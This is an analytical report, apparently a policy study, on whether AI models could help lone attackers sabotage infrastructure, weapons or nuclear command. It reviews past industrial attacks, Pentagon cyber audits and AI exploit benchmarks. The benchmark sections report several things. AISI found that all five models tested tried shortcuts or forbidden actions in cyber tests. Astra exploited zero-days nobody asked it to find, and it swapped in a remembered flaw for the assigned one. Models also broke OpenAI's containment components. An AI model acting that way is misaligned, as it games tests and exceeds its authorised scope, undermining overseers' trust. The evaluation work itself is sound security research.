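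At one site, the attackers added instructions that overrode those keeping the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without any warning to operators. This is close to what Triton's makers wanted, with far less effort, although a plant with a separate safety system would still have had that protection. The harm so far is modest, with disruption and financial loss "in a few cases". In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards compromised at least 75 devices.

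Pipedream, a toolkit that US agencies and security companies disclosed in April 2022, was designed to work at many plants. It contained modules for common controllers from Schneider Electric and Omron and for a communication standard that many manufacturers use. Researchers believed a state had built it, and they found it before any known use for sabotage. The agencies warned that it could let less skilled attackers imitate more skilled ones. AI models raise much the same worry, since they could also supply expertise that an attacker lacks.

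### Stopping a plant through its office computers

Some of the costliest disruptions did not involve tampering with machinery. In May 2021, criminals using the DarkSide ransomware locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel consumed on the US East Coast. They got in with the password to an old remote-access account. They did not attack the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the US government later recovered.

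NotPetya did far more damage. US prosecutors allege that Unit 74455 released it in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian tax program, after which it spread by itself. It was designed to destroy data but looked like ransomware. The White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. SC Media names the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck among the main victims. The three victims in the indictment lost nearly $1 billion between them. One of them, Heritage Valley, which runs two hospitals in Pennsylvania, lost critical systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

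The table lists the nine cases. The team sizes are the least reliable figures, because most are outsiders' estimates or counts of the people prosecutors have charged.

| Attack | Suspected actor | Team and preparation | What the attackers reached | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | United States and Israel | 5–10 core developers for about six months, plus support; years of planning | Centrifuge controllers | About 1,000 centrifuges damaged | Months |
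| Ukraine, 2015 | Russian military intelligence | Team size unknown; six months or more of access | Control systems of three electricity distributors | 225,000 customers without power | 1–6 hours; months for the computers |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Same unit | Team size and time unknown; custom malware | One transmission substation | About a fifth of Kyiv's supply cut | About an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Russian defence ministry institute | Possibly several teams; campaign of about four months | Safety controllers | Two emergency shutdowns | More than a week after the second |
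| NotPetya, worldwide, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | Four alleged developers; time unknown | Ordinary office and company computers | About $10 billion of damage | Days to a month or more |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Criminals | Small group with ready-made ransomware; about a week of access | Office computers | Company halted its pipeline | Five days to restart |
| Pipedream, made public 2022 | Probably a state | Unknown | No known victim | None known | Not applicable |
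| Poland, 2025 | Russian state group | A week inside the smaller heat plant; perhaps nine months at the larger | Farm and plant controllers, plant computers | Farms out of contact; one turbine stopped | Short outage at the smaller plant |
| US water and energy sites, 2026 | Iran-affiliated group | Unknown | Controllers exposed to the internet | Disruption and losses in a few cases | Unpublished |

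### What limited the harm

The attackers who manipulated a particular process first had to learn how it worked. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the attackers at Petro Rabigh gathered the safety system's logs and studied how it communicated before installing Triton on it. In Poland, the attackers failed to connect to some of the smaller plant's motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. An AI model that can read engineering documents quickly might shorten this stage considerably if its user has already stolen them.

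Access to equipment that matches the target's is harder to replace. Stuxnet's planners reportedly had the same type of centrifuge to practise on. Triton's makers had to fit their tool to one version of one controller, and it still failed at the live plant. A lone attacker could buy a common controller but would almost certainly have no refinery to connect it to. They would have to test the attack in a simulation or on the real target, where a mistake could alert the owner.

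Safety equipment and some luck saved Petro Rabigh. The attackers had already compromised at least six safety controllers, and E&E News's sources believed that they were keeping their access for later and tripped the plant in August by accident. A better-written tool might have gone unnoticed until they used it. The attackers could not compromise the controllers whose physical key switch was in the correct position, which blocked any new program. An AI model cannot turn such a switch, however good it is at writing exploits. The FBI and its partner agencies now recommend a similar precaution against the Iran-linked attacks, advising owners of one manufacturer's controllers to set the physical switch to "run".

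Manual operation also works whatever the attacker's skill, as long as a site has people who can reach the equipment and know how to run it. The Ukrainian companies had such people, but the substations at the Polish wind farms are normally unstaffed, so someone would have to travel there first. Manual operation doesn't help if equipment is already broken, so the failed attempt on Kyiv's relays in 2016 is more worrying than the hour-long power cut caused by the same attack.

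Some attackers chose to do less than they could. At Petro Rabigh, they could also have seized the rest of the plant, and according to E&E News the outcome depended on their restraint. CERT Polska judged that the attackers at the wind farms had enough access to risk interrupting generation, but they cut only communications, perhaps by choice or perhaps because they didn't know how to go further. A state may hold back to keep its access for later, but someone who wants as many casualties as possible has no such reason. The harm in these cases may therefore understate what a less cautious attacker would do with the same access.

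### Does sabotage favour strong states?

In a 2013 article, the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of the strong over the weak. Lucas Kello of Oxford University disagreed, and argued that cyber weapons were potent, widely affordable and expensive to defend against. In their published letters, *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), Lindsay asked why, if Kello was right, there had not been more major attacks. Stuxnet was then the only cyberattack known to have damaged physical infrastructure.

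Lindsay first points out that the US government had reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum did not include the expertise that American and Israeli intelligence agencies had built up over decades. Iran had neglected simple precautions, using default passwords and leaving known flaws unpatched. Even so, the attackers needed years of planning and reconnaissance.

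Lindsay then argues that secrecy limited what the attackers could attempt. Stuxnet gradually made enrichment less efficient instead of causing a sudden breakdown, which suggests to him that its planners feared discovery. When outsiders discovered the worm, security experts around the world analysed it, and Iran received their advice and the patches for free. A research summary from Harvard's Belfer Center supports him on cost, arguing that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and that physical sabotage is often more expensive to carry out than to prevent.

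The $300 million covered several projects, so it is not the price of Stuxnet. A more serious problem is that much of Lindsay's argument concerns what states stand to gain, while the question here is about individuals. He points out that most of the harm people could do with everyday objects never happens, because nobody benefits. Box cutters became lethal when al-Qaeda's hijackers had a motive to use them. By the same reasoning, only the need for money, skill and secrecy holds back a person who wants destruction for its own sake, and an AI model could reduce at least the first two. *Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025), a later book, argues that hackers, like spies, depend on clandestine organisations and on weaknesses in the institutions they exploit. A model that does a whole team's work would remove part of the need for an organisation.

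NotPetya is the strongest evidence against him. Its makers didn't need to understand Merck's production lines or Maersk's port terminals to stop them, because both depended on ordinary Windows computers. Microsoft had issued a patch three months earlier for one of the flaws NotPetya used. The attackers did no reconnaissance at these sites, yet NotPetya caused far greater financial losses than any of the carefully targeted attacks.

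Lindsay can fairly reply that a military intelligence unit built NotPetya, partly from a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. It also broke no turbines or centrifuges, and most victims recovered by rebuilding their computers. NotPetya therefore weakens his claim about economic disruption but leaves his claim about physical sabotage mostly intact. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers both economic damage and deaths. An attacker could do very large economic damage with software that spreads widely, without knowing what each machine controls, but even NotPetya would have had to cost twenty times as much to reach $200 billion. Deliberately killing thousands of people through industrial equipment would probably require the detailed knowledge that the attackers behind Stuxnet and Triton took so long to assemble.

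### Access held in reserve

Some intruders have done no visible damage. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a crisis or war. China denies this. Dragos found that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid, the kind of plant knowledge that earlier saboteurs had needed.

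Nobody outside the group knows how much damage it could do. Much of its access was to office networks, and the evidence from past cases is mixed on how serious such access is. In the second case announced with the Triton charges, US prosecutors accuse three officers of Center 16, a unit of Russia's FSB security service, of breaking into energy companies between 2012 and 2017. They allege that the unit put malware on more than 17,000 devices, including power companies' controllers, and that Russia could have used such access to cause damage "at a future time of its choosing". At one American nuclear plant, though, the intruders reached only the business network.

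That unit may since have carried out a destructive attack. CERT Polska attributes the Polish sabotage to a group linked to Center 16, while the security firms ESET and Dragos have blamed a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). If CERT Polska is right, hackers best known for gaining access quietly have turned to destruction, and their first such attack in Poland stopped one turbine for a short time. This single case does not prove that Volt Typhoon would do no better.

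### Missing cases

The public record makes sabotage look easier than it is because it omits attacks that defenders stopped early and never announced. It also omits successful operations that governments still keep secret, so sabotage looks rarer than it is. Victims can also fail to recognize an attack. The heat plant in Poland reported its shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other incidents that day. Without those incidents, the shutdown might still be attributed to a contractor's mistake.

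These attacks are weakest as evidence of how much AI would help an attacker, because none of the attackers had a model that could supply the scarce expertise. Their six months inside the Ukrainian networks may have included weeks of difficult analysis that a model could do in an afternoon, or long waits for an engineer to log in, which a model could not shorten. E-ISAC's account gives the total time but not the time spent on each.

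## What audits show about the security of military systems

Governments seldom admit that an enemy has hacked one of their weapons, so most public evidence about the security of military systems comes from auditors and official testers, and most of it is American. OpenAI's warning uses the phrase "military systems", which covers at least five kinds of target.

| Kind of system | What an intruder might do | What stands in an outsider's way |
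|---|---|---|
| Office and logistics networks | Steal plans, delay supplies, lock computers | The same defences as in a large company |
| Weapons with embedded computers, such as aircraft, ships and missiles | Disable the weapon or mislead its crew | Few direct internet connections; unusual hardware and software |
| Satellites and communications | Cut forces off from their commanders | Encryption and backup channels |
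| Bases | Stop work by cutting off power or water | Backup generators and stored supplies |
| Nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order a launch | Cause a launch, fake an attack, or silence the links | Isolated networks, old equipment, human authorisation |

An attacker can sometimes target a commercial service that a military uses instead of the military's own equipment. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems belonging to customers of Viasat, a commercial satellite company whose service the Ukrainian military used. The satellite kept working. Western governments attribute the attack to Russia.

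Disabling a weapon rarely kills thousands of people by itself. A warship that can't fire its missiles is in serious trouble during a battle, but in peacetime it only needs an expensive repair. For most of these targets, a lone attacker could cause a catastrophe only if a war, or a crisis close to one, was already under way. Nuclear command and control is the main exception, though a crisis makes a disaster much more likely there too.

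### The 2018 weapons audit

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on reports of tests that Pentagon teams ran on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. The testers found that nearly every system they examined had flaws that could stop a mission.

The test teams attacked the systems with permission, trying to get in, take control and stay unnoticed. They also assessed how well the operators detected the attack, responded and recovered. If the operators noticed nothing, the team told them about the attack to see how they would respond. The Pentagon distinguishes three starting positions for an attacker: an insider with a password and physical access, a "near-sider" with physical access only (such as a visitor touring a ship), and a remote user with neither.

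A two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up the default passwords for commercial or open-source software on the internet and got in because nobody had changed them. One team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live, and another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. In some cases, just scanning a system shut down parts of it.

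Operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to detect. On one system, the intrusion alarm correctly identified the attack, but the crew ignored it because it was always red. When a team forced another system to reboot, its operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

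Some programmes fared better. One system kept remote users out satisfactorily but failed to stop insiders and near-siders. This matters for the claim about people acting alone, because a stranger with an AI model normally starts as a remote user. GAO doesn't say how many of the successful break-ins began remotely.

One weapons programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and a test team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials blamed a contractor's error. Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested, and pointed to lists of security controls they had installed. Others complained that the tests were unrealistic because testers had design information and access that an enemy would lack. Test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed the complaint because a real adversary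 doesn't face the testers' limits on time and money.

That answer is convincing for a foreign intelligence service, which can spend years stealing design documents, but less so for one person. An AI model would do a lot of patient technical work for that person, but it would not supply the documents or physical access to the ship.

The audit may also understate the weaknesses. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate ability and generally did not test industrial control systems, although ships use these to run engines and fire suppression. Sometimes they were not allowed to test a contractor's network. However, GAO cautioned that programmes might fix flaws before a weapon entered service, and that its examples did not apply to every system.

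Guessed passwords and free software were enough once the testers had access, so these weapons were protected largely by the difficulty of reaching them, not by a shortage of brilliant exploits. This casts some doubt on the theory that AI is what attackers have lacked. Many weapons share commercial software with the outside world, and a model that finds zero-days would add most against those that are well maintained. GAO also found that weapons have more ways in than their managers assumed, including radio and radar receivers.

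Warnings about unskilled attackers long predate capable AI. GAO said in 2004 that the military's move to internet technology gave attackers "with limited knowledge and technical skills" a better chance of doing great damage. No publicly known attack by such a person has since disabled a major weapon. This is weak reassurance, because few people may have tried and the Pentagon would have good reason to keep a successful attack secret.

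### What the Pentagon has fixed

By the time of the 2018 audit, the Pentagon had begun to apply its cybersecurity rules explicitly to weapons, and Congress had told it to evaluate every weapon system by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether these steps were working. Patching was particularly difficult. Officials on one programme were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months, because an error that would only inconvenience email users might make an aircraft crash.

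GAO's follow-up audit in 2021 found that programmes had better access to expertise and tested more often. But three of the five contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them, and a contractor has little reason to build protections that nobody has ordered. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covered 24 of the Pentagon's business systems, which are not weapons. It found that two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats and four had no plan for moving to "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking every user and device on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside.

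The newest evidence on weapons is the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, 4 not survivable and 2 partly so. The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, had passed. The higher pass rate is weak evidence of progress, because if each system still had a 30% chance of passing, at least 6 of 12 would pass about one time in eight. The office also tests different systems each year, and survivability covers missiles and jamming as well as hacking.

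The office also pays for red teams, groups that imitate enemy hackers against working military networks. In fiscal 2025, these teams found it harder to get in and to stay in. DOT&E added that the teams need more resources, so part of the difficulty may reflect their own limits rather than stronger defences. Red teams had reported the same trend years earlier, but the office found in fiscal 2018 that the improvements were "not outpacing the growing capabilities of potential adversaries" (quoted in Edwards, 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*).

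In its fiscal 2022 report, DOT&E wrote that years of assessments supported the zero-trust assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks. A year later, it said that military commands almost always did better when reassessed. Both findings can be true, because a skilled team can still break into a network that improves every year. Without published success rates, outsiders cannot tell how hard breaking in has become.

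Some of the remaining weaknesses require an attacker to be there in person. In nine missions in fiscal 2025, teams tested the physical security of military sites, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would let an intruder attack the computers. Other weaknesses arise because systems are connected. The test office warns that as more missions share the same cloud services, the risks to all of them become concentrated there. The Pentagon is also trying to address this through CORA-P, a programme that, according to a budget entry reproduced by HigherGov, looks for gaps between linked systems instead of checking each one separately. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February 2026, sets procedures for testing weapons earlier, while engineers are still designing them.

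Secrecy hides both the worst findings and the repairs. In March 2025, for example, the test office finished assessing how well upgrades to the Tomahawk cruise missile's planning and control systems withstand cyberattack. The result is classified, so the public report doesn't show whether the upgrades passed. Secrecy denies a lone attacker a list of targets, but it also keeps outside experts from finding the flaws first.

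### Bases that depend on civilian utilities

The easiest way to disrupt a military base may be to attack its electricity supplier. In 2009, GAO found that 31 of the Pentagon's 34 most critical assets relied mainly on commercial power grids. A base's own defences don't protect a substation outside the fence, which may belong to a small utility with little money for security. US agencies suspect that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group found in American utilities, was preparing to exploit this kind of weakness in a war.

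Bases have backup generators, and since 2017 the US Army has required its bases to be able to supply critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days. Congress requires that by the end of fiscal 2030 energy for critical missions be available 99.9% of the time, which allows for less than nine hours of failure a year. A power cut as short as those in Ukraine would barely disrupt a well-prepared base. A much longer cut could delay a deployment, particularly if it also stopped the railways, ports and fuel suppliers that serve the base.

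The military's industrial control systems have had less scrutiny. GAO reported in 2018 that weapons programmes did not always know which of these systems their weapons contained. The test office planned assessments with the Space Force for fiscal 2026 that would include the defence of such systems.

A lone attacker would need the same abilities to shut down a utility near a military base as to shut down any other utility. The base gives hostile states another motive to attack and makes an outage more serious in wartime, but it doesn't make the attack easier.

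### Three routes to nuclear disaster

Two studies from 2018 examine hacking and nuclear weapons. Page Stoutland and Samantha Pitts-Kiefer wrote *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis wrote *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* for Chatham House, a British policy institute. Together they describe three ways an intrusion could lead to nuclear use: an unauthorised launch, a false warning of attack, and a loss of communications during a crisis.

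An unauthorised launch is the hardest of these to cause. American crews check a launch order against sealed codes, and for land-based missiles, officers in two separate control centres normally have to turn their keys. An outsider would have to forge a valid order or bypass the crews altogether. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider it possible that an adversary could gain control of a weapon with help from a cyberattack, but their scenario also involves theft or the defeat of physical security devices.

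Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a prominent critic of nuclear policy, wrote that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s had found a way for outsiders to seize electronic control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. Controlling the transmitter would not have given them valid codes, but by Blair's account, the Navy thought the flaw serious enough to devise new procedures for validating orders and retrain its submarine crews.

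A false warning would have to convince the people authorised to launch. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. A faulty computer chip caused similar alarms the following June. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The United States still looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, so a hacker would have to make both show the same false attack within the few minutes leaders have to decide.

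Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer worry most about such a warning during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. Unal and Lewis add that leaders might rely on false data without knowing it, or stop trusting accurate data once they suspect an intrusion. An outsider could more easily cause the second problem, because an intruder might damage confidence in a system without controlling it.

Cutting communications would probably demand the least of an attacker. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off a Wyoming base's normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The military has backup links, including aircraft that can take over as command posts, so cutting every link would be extremely difficult. But a partial failure could be dangerous. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, pointed out in 2018 that some satellites carry both nuclear and ordinary military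 communications, or watch for both kinds of attack. If hackers disabled one during a conventional war, its owner might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike.

Isolation blocks most outsiders on all three routes. A model working over the internet can't reach a network with no internet connection unless somebody carries malicious software inside. Stuxnet's planners are thought to have done this at Natanz with infected USB drives, but they had the resources of intelligence agencies. In a 2017 study of Britain's Trident submarines, Stanislav Abaimov and Paul Ingram noted that a submarine is cut off at sea, but its software passes through suppliers and maintenance yards first.

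Old equipment can also make a system harder to attack. In 2016, GAO reported that a system coordinating US nuclear forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks. An attacker, with or without an AI model, would find little public software of that kind to study. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019, and the wider modernisation of nuclear command will bring in newer software, which will make the system easier to maintain but may also be more familiar to attackers.

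Official reviews contain little public information about how well these barriers work. In 2021, Congress ordered an independent review of nuclear safeguards. DOT&E assessed parts of the nuclear command network in fiscal 2025 and saw "measurable improvements" in how defenders combined information from different parts of the network during an exercise, but it published nothing about the vulnerabilities it found. Even less information is available about other countries. In 2013, a senator asked General Robert Kehler, then the commander of US nuclear forces, whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles. Kehler said he didn't know.

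Unal and Lewis expect non-state groups to attempt such attacks, but nothing in the public record suggests that one person could complete any of the three routes alone. An individual could more realistically add to the confusion, for example by disabling a commercial satellite service or a public warning system at a critical moment, perhaps without understanding what they had disrupted.

### What the Pentagon said about AI in 2026

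In September 2026, a week after OpenAI released Astra, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton told a conference that the Pentagon had put off maintaining its networks "to our potential peril". Stanton runs the Defense Information Systems Agency and commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that he called the ways an enemy could use AI agents "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity".

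Stanton also said that AI had caused a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities across networks that had gone nearly 30 years without major upgrades, according to Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* article. The rise could largely reflect the discovery of existing flaws, since AI models can find them by searching old software. Those flaws are still dangerous if attackers learn of them before the Pentagon patches them. In the same article, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology says AI tools now let attackers combine minor flaws into major breaches, which only elite hackers could once do.

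These warnings concern networks more than weapons, and the officials giving them are asking for money to modernise. They are still notable because the officials are describing their own systems. Other Pentagon leaders have spoken more generally. According to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the weaponisation of AI models concerning and said that companies have a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation. In *'We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,' Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026), Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, argues for using technology to make better use of the Pentagon's skilled staff.

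The military is now planning its own AI defenders. The Pentagon has asked for proposals for Project Griffin, a pilot programme to build defensive agents. Lawrence (2026) reports, in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire network-defence team of AI agents, with roles such as network analyst. The team is still only a plan, and neither project has published results.

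Stanton also wants the Pentagon's networks to become more alike. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) reports that he said in November the military could not move fast enough without a standard architecture. A uniform network is easier to patch, and an AI defender that learns one part of it can work on the rest. But, as critics of software monocultures have long argued, a single flaw can then expose the whole network. The benefit of standardisation will depend on whether defenders can patch the network faster than an attacker can move through it.

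## Tests of what AI models can break into

Pentagon test teams often broke into weapon systems using guessed passwords and free software, which takes no exceptional skill from a person or a model. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns systems whose owners have protected them much more carefully. Researchers test models' ability to break into computer systems in three main ways.

| Design | What the model gets | What success shows | What it leaves open |
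|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit benchmark | A flaw that somebody has already found and patched | The model can turn a flaw into a working exploit | Whether it could have found the flaw, or remembered the answer from its training |
| Search for unknown flaws | A current product and a goal | The model can find something nobody had reported | How often it would succeed elsewhere |
| Cyber range | A copy of a network, usually with a first foothold in it | The model can plan and carry out a long series of steps | Whether it could do so while defenders respond |

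Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computers, explains in *FrontierCyber* that the weaknesses of benchmarks and live searches are hard to avoid. Anyone can rerun a benchmark, but a high score may come partly from memorized answers. Memory can't account for the discovery of a new flaw, but nobody can repeat the search fairly once the flaw is public. The flaw may also be harmless, for instance because it sits in code that the finished product never runs.

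### Exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives the flawed code, the patch and a short description. Software checks how many of 16 abilities the model demonstrates. The last is the ability to run any code the attacker chooses inside V8, which in a browser is roughly like taking over one tab. Taking over the whole computer would require further exploits.

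*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got that far with 21 of the 41 flaws. None of the other models tested got that far with any. By September, Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest setting for how long it reasons, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

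The perfect score may overstate Astra's ability, because OpenAI warned that Astra may have seen these old flaws in its training data. In OpenAI's example, Astra received the description and patch for one flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to run its code.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. A limit on the number of steps lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when it hit limits less often. OpenAI says some of the flaws may not let an attacker run code, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

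The two tests differ in ways unrelated to memorisation, so the drop from 100% to 39.0% does not measure how much Astra had memorised. On the older set, Astra earned full credit for a flaw if it succeeded once in five attempts, and some credit for partial progress. The newer score is how often Astra managed to run code, and it must be an average over repeated attempts, because 39% of 20 is 7.8, which is not a whole number. The newer set also included official releases of Chrome, which are harder to attack than V8 alone. While working on the newer set, Astra discovered two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find and used them in its exploit chains.

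ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. Its current version has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the rest of the machine). Astra exploited 42.4% of them, Sol 30.3%, and the version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards 30.4%. In May, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws, about 17%, but with a two-hour limit and some protections switched off, so the figures are not directly comparable.

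Mythos Preview also captured 69 more of ExploitGym's targets through flaws other than the intended ones. The benchmark rightly leaves these out of its main score, which measures a particular skill, but an attacker could use any flaw that works. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This cheating makes their scores harder to interpret, and similar behaviour could also help a criminal.

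Tests on known flaws are also realistic in one respect, because a model given a patch in a benchmark is in much the same position as an attacker on the day a company publishes one. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a patch helps an attacker locate the flaw it repairs.

Most of these tests supply the source code, the human-readable form of a program. Attackers usually don't have the source code for commercial products, so they have to work out what a program does from its machine instructions. OpenAI tested this skill with SRE-Bench, which contains 262 program files built from 19 private programs, including firmware (the software built into devices). Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol. Keeping source code secret therefore seems to offer much less protection than it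 used to, though understanding a program is only the first step towards breaking it.

### Mythos Preview and unknown flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These exploits worked against the engine on its own, so they would not have taken over a complete browser.

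The same team tested the models on about 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone who could reach a machine over the internet take full control of it if it ran a certain file-sharing service. The model also wrote the exploit within hours, without human help after the first request.

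Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Many people acting alone could afford that, although crashing a machine is much less useful to an attacker than controlling it.

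After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of protection kept it from turning any of them into a working exploit. Its only successful kernel exploits gave administrator's rights to a user who already had an ordinary account on the machine. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps a cloud service's customers separate from one another, but could not exploit it.

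Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of protection. Some make an attack impossible unless the attacker has another flaw to get around them. Others only make it tedious, which used to deter people because skilled hackers have limited time. A model can do the tedious work without taking up a hacker's time, so the second kind is likely to become much less effective.

### Can smaller models do the same?

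Restricting access to the best models would achieve little if cheap models that anyone can download could match Mythos Preview. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a rival system for finding flaws, tested eight smaller models in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave them the piece of code that contained the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight spotted it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Results varied widely on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, where one small model reconstructed the whole problem and another described the code as robust.

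These models had a large advantage, because Fort had already directed them to the relevant code. Many also reported flaws that weren't there. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three runs each, only one correctly labelled it safe every time. A model that reports flaws in all code would also pass the first test, so the "eight out of eight" result is little evidence of skill without the second test. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that small models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises public discussion for often ignoring this limit.

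Later work removed part of the advantage. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that uses small models to scan entire codebases. The program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports similar success in August with Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. It attributes much of this success to the workflow that directs the models. But the choice of model still matters. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in a replication by the company Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

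These replications are strong evidence that many models can *find* serious flaws, given a well-designed workflow. They are much weaker evidence that those models can write exploits, which is where Mythos Preview stood out most. Small models may already serve defenders well, because defenders mostly need to find flaws, while an attacker also needs an exploit. Designing the workflows also took expertise, but that barrier won't last for workflows that their makers publish, as AISLE has done.

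### Astra against a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's best evidence that Astra is Critical comes from two trials that its own security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because in most AI-assisted work of this kind, a specialist chooses where to look and stops the model from pursuing dead ends.

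The first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. A victim would only have had to open a web page file.

The second target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and gained an administrator's rights from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI first wrote that Astra had combined several flaws, but the later system card mentions only one in the finished exploit. To use the exploit, an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. An intruder could get that far through the browser, but OpenAI did not report an attack that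 combined both steps.

Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, consists of 22 challenges modelled on components that OpenAI uses to contain programs and process files. Astra broke 10 and Sol broke 1. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI surrounds these components with further barriers, so the test shows how well Astra gets through a first layer of defence.

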